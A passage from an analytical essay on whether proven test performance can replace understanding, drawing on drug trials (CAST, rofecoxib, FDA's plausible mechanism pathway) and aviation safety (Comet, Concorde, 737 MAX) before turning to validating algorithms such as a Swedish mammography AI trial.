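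The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was a demanding test of this reasoning. Its investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs, and included in the main comparison only those whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed. This confirmed that a drug had the effect the theory predicted in each of these patients. The investigators then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

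The investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up roughly once in 10,000 such trials.

This is the strongest case for putting tests above theory. Each doctor saw the extra beats disappear from the heart tracing, so the drugs seemed to work. When a patient died, the doctor could blame the heart disease, and no individual doctor had enough patients to notice that the death rate had more than doubled. Only a comparison with similar people who were not taking the drugs could reveal the increase.

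The trial didn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant, however. Doctors had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they had only assumed that this would save lives. Cardiologists later attributed the deaths to another effect of the drugs, which slow the electrical signal spreading through the heart. In a scarred heart, this can let the signal circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy, but avoid it after a heart attack. The trial alone could not have established this distinction, because all its patients had had a heart attack.

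### What researchers use mechanisms for

Mechanisms help researchers choose which drugs to test, and this choice affects how much anyone should trust a favourable result. Suppose that one in ten of the drugs companies test works, and that 80% of the working drugs and 5% of the useless ones pass a trial. Out of 1,000 drugs, 80 that work and 45 that don't would pass, so 64% of the drugs that passed would work. If companies picked chemicals at random and only one in 1,000 worked, about 50 useless drugs and at most one working drug would pass. Fewer than 2% of the favourable results would then be right, even though the trials were just as rigorous. If every drug also had to pass a second trial, the share of passing drugs that work would rise to about 97% in the first case and 20% in the second.

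Companies can improve their odds without a correct theory, as Cade and Stone did, but a correct theory can improve them greatly. Researchers knew that an abnormal enzyme drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, so they looked for a molecule to block that enzyme. In an early trial of the resulting drug, imatinib, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients in the first phase of the disease who took an adequate dose.

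Knowing the mechanism also narrows the range of doses to test. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot. Platelets can't replace the enzyme, so the effect of a small daily dose accumulates over a platelet's life of about ten days. This explains why people can reduce their risk of a heart attack with much less aspirin than they would need for a headache. Without that knowledge, researchers would have had less reason to test such small doses, although they still needed trials to confirm that those doses worked.

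Researchers have to reason from mechanisms to predict interactions between drugs, because a thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs and nobody can run a trial of each. For example, a liver enzyme normally converts the hay fever drug terfenadine into a harmless product before much of it reaches the heart. Some antifungal drugs and antibiotics block that enzyme, so terfenadine builds up and can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Once pharmacologists knew this, they could warn people against taking terfenadine with any drug that blocks the enzyme, including drugs that no one had yet combined with it.

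Doctors face a similar problem with patients who were not included in any trial. A result has *external validity* if it holds for people, places and times other than those tested. Trials often exclude pregnant women, very old people and people with several illnesses, so a doctor who treats them has to judge whether they differ from the trial's patients in a way that matters to the drug. If the kidneys remove a drug from the body, a patient with failing kidneys probably needs less of it, while a patient with a broken wrist probably doesn't. Doctors can't learn this from the trial's results if neither kind of patient took part.

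Such reasoning can fail badly. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within hours. Researchers later traced the reaction to a difference between human and monkey immune cells whose importance they hadn't recognized. Researchers need to understand mechanisms to decide what to try next, but the first people to receive a drug still take a risk.

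### Whether causal claims need both kinds of evidence

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. If this claim, known as the *Russo-Williamson thesis*, is right, statistical evidence alone is not enough.

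Supporters of the thesis that establishing a cause requires evidence of a mechanism cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his explanation that they were carrying something from corpses to their patients, and it gained acceptance only after scientists had found that germs cause disease. The case supports the thesis as a description of how doctors form beliefs, but the thesis is less convincing as advice, because doctors who waited for the mechanism let women die whom they could have saved.

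Aspirin and lithium look like counterexamples to the thesis that establishing a causal claim requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, since doctors were sure these drugs worked without knowing how. The thesis can still hold if it requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists. In 2011 the philosopher Phyllis Illari clarified that the two kinds of evidence differ in what they are evidence of, not in the type of study they come from. A good randomised trial can provide both, because if it rules out luck and bias, something in the body must connect the drug to the outcome. Read this way, the thesis is quite plausible, but it does little to weaken the argument that proven performance is enough.

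People sometimes disbelieve a randomised trial because no known mechanism could explain its result. In 2001 the Israeli physician Leonard Leibovici published a trial of prayer for 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000 he divided them into two groups at random, and someone prayed for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays, by statistically significant margins. Almost everyone attributes the result to luck, because they know of no way for a prayer to affect a fever that ended years earlier. Someone who judged treatments only by trial results would have no good reason to treat this trial differently from one of a new antibiotic.

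Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, is more sceptical about mechanisms than Russo and Williamson are. In a 2011 paper he pointed out that doctors have justifiably accepted treatments on comparative evidence alone, and that plausible mechanisms have often led them to do harm. His examples of harm include the heart rhythm drugs. But he also gave a qualified defence of *mechanistic reasoning*, which means inferring a treatment's effect on patients from knowledge of mechanisms. He counts it as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no important gaps, and if the person reasoning has allowed for mechanisms being complex and not always producing the same result.

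The reasoning behind the heart rhythm drugs fails this standard because nobody had shown that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. Such gaps are much easier to see afterwards, and in the 1980s most cardiologists would probably have said their chain of reasoning was complete. Howick's standard is useful because it makes people check each step, but anyone applying it to a new drug should expect to overlook something, which is a good reason to run a trial whenever possible.

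### Rare harms and rofecoxib

In the opinion piece *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) used the comparison with drugs to argue for rigorous testing of AI. He wrote that people can live with poorly understood drugs because "any hidden dangers would very likely have been exposed" during testing. That is reasonable for common dangers but too optimistic for rare ones.

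Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure. By the rule of three, the trial can rule out a rate of liver failure above about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, up to about 2,000 of them could have liver failure, even though nobody in the trial did. If half of the 3,000 patients in the trial had taken a placebo, the limit would be 1 in 500, because only 1,500 people would have taken the drug.

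A harm that is already common for other reasons is harder still to detect, because researchers have to notice slightly more cases than expected. This happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Its designers used what Vane and others had learned about aspirin, which blocks two related enzymes, one that helps protect the stomach and one that promotes inflammation. Rofecoxib blocks mainly the second.

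In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. As the theory predicted, those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. They also had several times as many heart attacks, though the numbers were small. Merck suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether naproxen was protecting people or rofecoxib was harming them.

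A later Merck trial settled the question. It compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues, who had studied the medical records of 1.4 million people, estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

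Studies after approval therefore included more patients, followed them for longer, and chose patients more like those in ordinary practice. Waiting for doctors to report problems would probably not have been enough. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Researchers again needed a comparison group.

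Research on mechanism had provided an early warning. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues reported that drugs of this type reduce a substance that helps prevent clots without reducing another that promotes them. This did not prove harm, and Merck had its own mechanistic explanation involving naproxen. But the finding was a good reason to run a large trial designed to measure heart attacks, years before trials designed for other purposes had recorded enough of them to show the risk.

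### Approval when no trial is possible

Some diseases have too few patients for a randomised trial. In February 2025 a baby boy with CPS1 deficiency, a severe inherited disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood, received a gene-editing treatment that researchers designed for his mutation. According to *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, he had doses at about seven and eight months old, under a permission that covered only him.

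In November 2025 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, outlined a way to approve treatments for which nobody can run a trial. *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) proposes using knowledge of the mechanism to partly replace the trial. The proposal became a draft guidance document in February 2026.

FDA set out the main criteria when it released the draft. The developer has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the treatment acts on it, or on a biological process close to it. There must be good records of the disease's *natural history*, meaning how it develops without treatment. The developer also has to confirm that the treatment reached its target, for example that it edited the gene. For traditional approval, patients should then show a better clinical outcome or course of disease, or an improvement in a biological measurement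 already established as a predictor of benefit. Suppressing extra heartbeats would have failed that last condition, because no one had established that it predicted survival.

The legal standard of substantial evidence stays the same, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains, but developers can meet it in new ways. The first study in people can be the main evidence for approval, and it can compare each patient's condition before and after treatment. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), notes that data on the mechanism can count as confirmatory evidence, but that FDA must still be able to tell that the treatment, and not a natural change in the disease, caused the improvement.

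When only a few patients have been treated, the strength of the evidence depends on the disease's natural history, meaning how it progresses without treatment. Suppose only 1% of untreated children with a disease live to the age of five. If a treatment had no effect, the probability that two treated children would both reach five is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If half of untreated children reach five, the probability is 1 in 4, and the same two survivors are weak evidence that the treatment works. The calculation also assumes that the two children were no healthier at the start than earlier patients were. A randomised trial addresses that problem by assigning patients to treatment by chance. Without one, researchers have to rely on knowing the disease well.

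Under the framework, FDA would accept fewer tests because the developer knows more about the cause of the disease and how the treatment acts on it. This is the reverse of the usual argument for opaque algorithms, that more testing makes up for less understanding. The framework is therefore no precedent for an algorithm that is neither well understood nor well tested. Ropes & Gray report that FDA also considers well-defined and validated manufacturing especially important here, because the studies are short and include so few people.

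FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is a draft with non-binding recommendations that was open for comment until 27 April 2026. In October, the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), with comments due by 27 November. The same month, FDA began a broader initiative to redesign how it reviews drugs for rare diseases.

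Critics disagree about whether the framework is too loose or too strict. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for mutations that affect one person or a handful of people, but worry that its use will spread and lower FDA's standards. In the draft, FDA asks developers to explain why a randomised trial is not feasible, but its officials have said publicly that the framework could also apply to common diseases. Their concern about wider use seems the most serious objection, because researchers can usually run a randomised trial for a common disease, and the heart rhythm drugs show what can happen when a plausible mechanism is accepted instead.

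Patient groups, by contrast, complain that the natural history requirement is vague and could exclude many rare diseases because nobody has followed enough untreated patients, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study the effects of drugs in populations, points out that the draft assumes good natural history data and doesn't make clear which comparisons FDA will accept. Ropes & Gray doubt that FDA will be as flexible in practice as the draft suggests, because it has recently turned down several treatments for rare diseases and asked for more traditional randomised trials.

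The framework relies most heavily on mechanism when a developer wants to treat mutations that were not in the study. The FDA said in its announcement that a well-supported mechanism may justify adding new versions of a gene-editing product for patients with those mutations. Two former FDA officials, Scott Gottlieb and Maarika Kimbrell, want the final guidance to specify what evidence a developer needs before applying results from one version to another. They consider this especially important because the original data may come from a single child (Craven, 2026, *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway*).

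## How airliners come to be trusted

Airliners and drugs are nearly opposite cases, though people often pair them as things they trust without understanding. A company can run a trial large enough to show that a drug works while knowing little about how it works. Engineers know a great deal about how an airliner works, but no test before its first passenger flight could show that it is as safe as regulators require, so passengers' trust isn't based on test statistics. Engineering knowledge alone can't explain why flying is so safe either, because engineers have several times been wrong about details, and people died as a result.

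### What engineers know about wings

A wing turns the passing air downwards, and the pressure above the wing is lower than the pressure below it. Teachers disagree about which of these facts to present as the cause of the other. This dispute about wording is behind the popular saying "No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air", the headline of a 2020 *Scientific American* article. One common explanation, that air speeds up over the top of the wing so that it can rejoin the air underneath, is false.

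Engineers don't need to settle this argument to calculate lift. They solve equations of fluid motion known since the nineteenth century and check the answers in wind tunnels. For example, a 70-tonne airliner with 125 square metres of wing needs an average pressure difference of about 5,500 pascals, roughly 5% of atmospheric pressure at sea level.

Engineers can also predict fairly well when a wing will break. Regulators require a wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 until they snapped, at 1.54 times that load. In 2006 the wing of a test A380 broke just short of 1.5 times, and Airbus had to strengthen the design. An error of a few per cent is very good for a structural calculation, but the safety target for an airliner involves far smaller numbers.

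### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours or less. They worked this number out from past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk equally among them:

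1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, and all kinds together may cause one accident in 10 million hours. The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test for such a target directly. They considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If the system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it fails within ten hours is 1 − e^(−10λ). Setting this equal to 10⁻⁹ gives a λ of about 10⁻¹⁰, so the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years.

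A company could shorten the wait by testing many copies at once. With n copies running, the first failure should take about 10¹⁰/n hours. That is 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli note that companies can rarely afford more than ten. A single failure would also be weak evidence about the rate. To show by the rule of three that the rate is low enough, the copies would have to run for a total of about 30 billion hours without a failure.

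Programmers might hope to do better by fixing each bug they find and projecting how much further the program will improve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in every 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the experimental program would meet this standard after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone.

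DO-178C, the aviation industry's main software standard, requires more rigorous work the more harm a failure could do, but it doesn't require developers to estimate how often a program will fail. For the most critical programs, developers have to write down every requirement, link each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and test every decision in the code. These steps control how the software is developed, and the industry accepts that nobody can convert them into a failure rate.

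### Redundancy and common causes

For hardware, engineers rely on *redundancy*, which means fitting spare parts that can take over if others fail. If one unit fails on one flight in 10,000, and a second, independent unit can do the same job, both will fail on the same flight with a probability of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Engineers can test each unit in a laboratory for a failure rate of one in 10,000, then multiply the units' rates to estimate how often they would all fail together. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the sociologist John Downer describes this as the main way regulators arrive at failure rates too low for any test to show.

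The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both units, both will fail on about one flight in a million, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplication. Making each unit more reliable will help little if the shared cause remains.

In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them after gliding out of the cloud. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls. A maintenance error can also affect every engine, as when mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed airliner. In the Ariane 5 rocket, the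 backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one, so both shut down for the same reason.

Engineers can make backups differ from one another, for example by measuring altitude with both air pressure and radar. This makes the backups less likely to fail together, but their failures aren't fully independent, since a violent storm may disturb both instruments. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with software. Separate teams can each write a version of a program, but they may find the same parts of the problem hard and make mistakes in the same places. Measuring a joint failure rate as low as one in a billion would require the same impossible test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

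Spare parts can even add risk. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each fail on one flight in ten. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft, either to an explosion or because both engines fail, is 2.8%. With four, it is 3.9%. Losing all power becomes very unlikely, but there are twice as many engines that could explode. Real engines are far safer than this, but Boeing also argued, for its 777, that two engines were safer than four.

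### Downer's explanation of the safety record

Airliners in service have proved about as reliable as regulators predicted, which is surprising if tests are too short and the multiplication too unreliable to support predictions of one failure in a billion hours. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the predictions hold up because regulators really base them on how earlier aircraft performed, though their paperwork suggests that they rely on tests and models. On this account, regulators satisfy themselves that the changes in a new aircraft will do no harm, then assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors.

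This works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to change its designs *design stability*. Airliners have kept the same basic form for about seventy years. Manufacturers knew that electronic flight controls and lightweight composite materials would save airlines fuel, but waited until air forces had used both for decades. Air forces tolerate far higher crash rates than airlines do, so they in effect tested these technologies for the airlines.

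A service record allows regulators to predict how reliable an aircraft will be, but doesn't make it more reliable. Engineers do that by investigating accidents and near misses and correcting what they find, a process Downer, following the historian Edward Constant, calls *recursive practice*. Boeing keeps a volume of such lessons for the designers of its next aircraft. Stable designs and accident investigations support each other, because many lessons concern small details, such as how metal cracks around one arrangement of rivets. If designers changed the arrangement, they would lose the benefit of the lesson.

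In this account, tests are useful but can never prove that an airliner is safe. For example, engineers test an engine against bird strikes by running it at full power and firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed, whereas a service record reflects the bird strikes that actually happen in flight.

Downer concludes that other industries can't simply copy aviation's success. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, the world had only about 400 working nuclear reactors, of many different designs. Reactors have run for too few hours to check a very low predicted accident rate, and what their owners learn from one may not apply to another.

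### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew about twice as high as earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold much more pressure. International rules required a cabin to survive 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage, and de Havilland tested the Comet's to twice its working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company and the British regulator believed a cabin that could survive this test would not suffer from *fatigue*, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

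In 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, de Havilland tested for fatigue directly. It applied the working pressure to a cabin section from the earlier tests about 16,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company planned to use each aircraft for 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A committee listed every cause it could think of, and engineers modified the fleet to deal with each one. They considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's designers thought thousands of test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The two aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

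Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and simulated flights by pumping more water into the cabin. It had already made 1,230 real flights, and it burst after another 1,830 simulated ones. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains why the test section had lasted so much longer. Before the fatigue test, de Havilland had pumped the section to twice the working pressure in an unusually severe strength test, which stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through this, so the fatigue test did not show how long those aircraft would last.

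The court also noted that one cabin could survive at least nine times as many cycles as another built from the same drawings. A single test section couldn't show where in that range the other aircraft lay. In 1956 British rules began requiring companies to test for fatigue on a complete cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

The Comet is good evidence against relying only on counts of successes. The 16,000 successful cycles were real, but they came from an unrepresentative piece of metal. Engineers could not have learned this from the count; they had to understand fatigue. But they reached that understanding only after two crashes, so the case also supports Downer's view of how aviation engineers learn.

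Downer's account of the Comet crashes needs correcting. He writes that airliners have oval windows because two Comets, lost in 1953 and 1954, showed that rectangular windows cause cracks. Both of the crashes that investigators attributed to fatigue happened in 1954, and an Indian court blamed the 1953 crash near Calcutta on a storm. The cabin windows were roughly rectangular, but their corners had a radius of three inches. The Elba aircraft first cracked at an opening for a radio aerial in the roof, and Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that nobody ever found where the Naples aircraft first cracked. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later model with rounded windows that still cracked at its rivet holes under test. The industry did learn from the Comet, as Downer says, but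 the lessons covered stress around any hole and how to run a fatigue test, as well as the shape of windows.

Engineers still had more to learn about airliners in April 1988, when a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost an 18-foot strip of its roof in flight and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the 737's skin into small panels with straps between them to stop cracks from spreading, and had allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. It had also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as it expected in an aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But Downer (2010) points out in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the test fuselage was new, well made and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, flew short trips in salty air, and had badly glued joints that let water in. Tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Downer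 calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a reasonable but false belief among engineers. Such an accident is likely to happen again until engineers correct the belief, and after Aloha they changed how they inspect older aircraft.

### Concorde

Downer's main example of what happens without design stability is Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound. Its wings, alloys, cruising height and movable nose were new to airlines. Only 14 entered service, and between 1976 and 2003 they had one fatal accident, in July 2000, when a tyre burst on a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft and the debris ruptured a fuel tank. Downer says Concorde made about 50,000 flights, compared with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period, and concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

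Both flight counts seem to be wrong. British Airways alone made nearly 50,000 Concorde flights, and Air France flew the aircraft too. The French accident investigators counted 57 burst or deflated tyres, a rate of one in about 1,500 flights, which implies about 85,000 flights in total. The 737 figure looks about twice as high as it should be. Boeing had delivered only about 4,500 of them by the end of 2003, most of them in the later years, so each would have had to make 11 or 12 flights every day to reach that figure.

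By the corrected numbers, Concorde's fatal accident rate was still about 12 per million flights, more than ten times the rate for the 737s of its time. But a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. If Concorde's true rate had been one fatal accident per million flights, the chance of at least one in 85,000 flights would still have been about 8%. Before the crash Concorde had no fatal accidents, but by the rule of three, even that record couldn't rule out a rate of one in about 28,000 flights. So the accident count is only moderate evidence that Concorde was less safe.

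Concorde's tyres are better evidence. French investigators found that they failed more than 60 times as often as those of a modern long-haul airliner, and that debris from these failures had punctured fuel tanks on six earlier occasions. Airlines had made some changes after those incidents, but not enough. Concorde's unusual design made the hazard much more severe than it was on ordinary airliners, and because there were so few Concordes, there were few chances to learn how bad it could get.

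### Objections to Downer's account

Downer discusses the engineer Walter Vincenti and the historian Edward Constant, who think that sociologists make too much of the imperfections of tests. Engineers want useful things, and most of what they make works most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary machines, but he answers that a small doubt about a test matters much more when the claim is that something will fail only once in a billion hours. That seems right, because a test that is 99% representative is excellent for estimating how much fuel an engine burns, but the missing 1% may contain every condition that could destroy the aircraft.

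Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi raised a harder problem in a 2016 study of Boeing's 787, an airliner built largely of composites. Many engineers they studied regarded the change from aluminium as radical. Downer replies that a change should be judged by how innovative it really is, whatever engineers call it. But if he can decide how innovative a change was after seeing that it was safe, no evidence could count against him. He needs a measure of innovation that doesn't depend on the outcome, and the obvious one is how much relevant service experience the industry had beforehand.

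The 787 fits his theory quite well on that measure. The industry had decades of experience with composites in military aircraft and in smaller parts of airliners, and the 787's composite fuselage had no serious failure in its early years of service. The industry had much less experience with large lithium-ion batteries in airliners. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two did in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded the aircraft.

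Downer also overstates how much the service record can confirm. Large jets fly roughly 60 million hours a year worldwide, so the fleet would have to fly for about 50 years without a given kind of failure to show that it happens less than once in a billion hours. The record can show that system failures rarely destroy airliners, but not that each of the hundred or so dangerous kinds of failure is as rare as the target requires.

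The weakest part of the statistical case for an airliner's safety is the judgement that a new aircraft is similar enough to an old one for the old one's service record to apply. Every new aircraft differs from its predecessor in thousands of ways. The service record can't show which of these differences matter, so engineers have to work that out from what they know about how the parts function. They need the same knowledge to find the cause of an accident and fix it without creating another problem. Downer's account convincingly explains why engineering knowledge isn't enough by itself. But the people it describes understand the machine very well and use a service record to find their mistakes, so it gives little support to the idea that a service record can replace understanding.

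### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly a judgement of similarity can go wrong. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had presented the aircraft as a new version of a design that airlines had flown since the 1960s, but the MAX had larger engines that sat further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down in those conditions.

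The aircraft had two *angle-of-attack sensors*, small vanes that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Although many of the airliner's systems were duplicated, Boeing's design let one faulty sensor trigger a powerful movement of the tail. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

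Boeing's safety assessment allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor because Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had therefore classed such an activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". Regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 hours, a standard that one sensor can meet. Boeing tested its expectation in a simulator, but it didn't simulate a failed sensor, which also sets off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents had to find the cause while dealing with all of these at once.

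A September 2020 report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about four months after the first.

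Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The FAA staff who agreed did not know that Boeing had extended the system to work at low speeds and move the tail much further. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the changes, because it wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing had also known since 2017 that most of the fleet lacked a working alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It didn't tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

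Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in October 2019. These included the reliance on a single sensor, the mistaken assumptions about pilots and the missing information in the manual, but also poor maintenance and weak coordination between the two pilots. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and act only once each time the nose rises too far, and regulators required simulator training.

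MCAS was short, conventional software that worked as designed, and engineers could have understood everything about it before either crash. The knowledge existed, but not everyone who needed it had it. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees the crashes as part of a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He draws the same conclusion from an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of another MAX that had apparently left the factory without crucial bolts. If he is right, even a long service record is evidence about a company's future aircraft only while the company keeps the habits that produced that record.

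### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning doesn't fit easily into the way regulators approve aircraft software. A reviewer can point to any line of conventional code and ask which requirement it serves. But in a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, no single number can be matched to the task of recognising the runway's edge. Testing can't make up for this, because even if the network made no mistakes on a million independent images, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to three per million.

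The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called *learning assurance*. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway. They then have to show that their data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and give evidence that the system will perform as well on new inputs. In effect, EASA moves much of the checking from the code to the data. This makes the evidence more systematic, but someone still has to think of the conditions that matter, which de Havilland's engineers failed to do.

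EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Developers and accident investigators need to find out afterwards why a system behaved as it did, and pilots need information they can use during the flight. Without the first kind, investigators might know that a network had failed but not what to correct, and recursive practice would no longer work.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for turning this approach into formal specifications, which it linked to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA published a further concept paper in June 2026. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in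 the United States, but it was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Without an accepted standard, a company has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, since a system that changes is no longer the one engineers tested. The agency plans to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm, and to let that experience guide what it approves next.

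## Whether algorithms can be validated as drugs and aircraft are

The argument that proven performance is enough assumes that developers can test an algorithm as convincingly as drug companies test drugs. Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, make this argument in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023). They recommend rigorous validation instead of explanations, modelled on clinical trials of poorly understood drugs.

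A good test result justifies relying on a system only if the result carries over to ordinary use. The system has to stay the same, the test cases have to resemble real ones, and the testers have to measure the outcome that matters. Failures have to come to light both during the test and afterwards, and the system must not behave differently because someone is testing it. Drugs meet some of these conditions without any effort from the company, whereas with an algorithm someone has to check every one. A tablet, for example, has the same chemistry in a trial as it does at home, and it can't detect that it is in a trial.

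### The Swedish mammography trial

Algorithms can pass a trial as demanding as those for drugs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with higher scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or the usual one.

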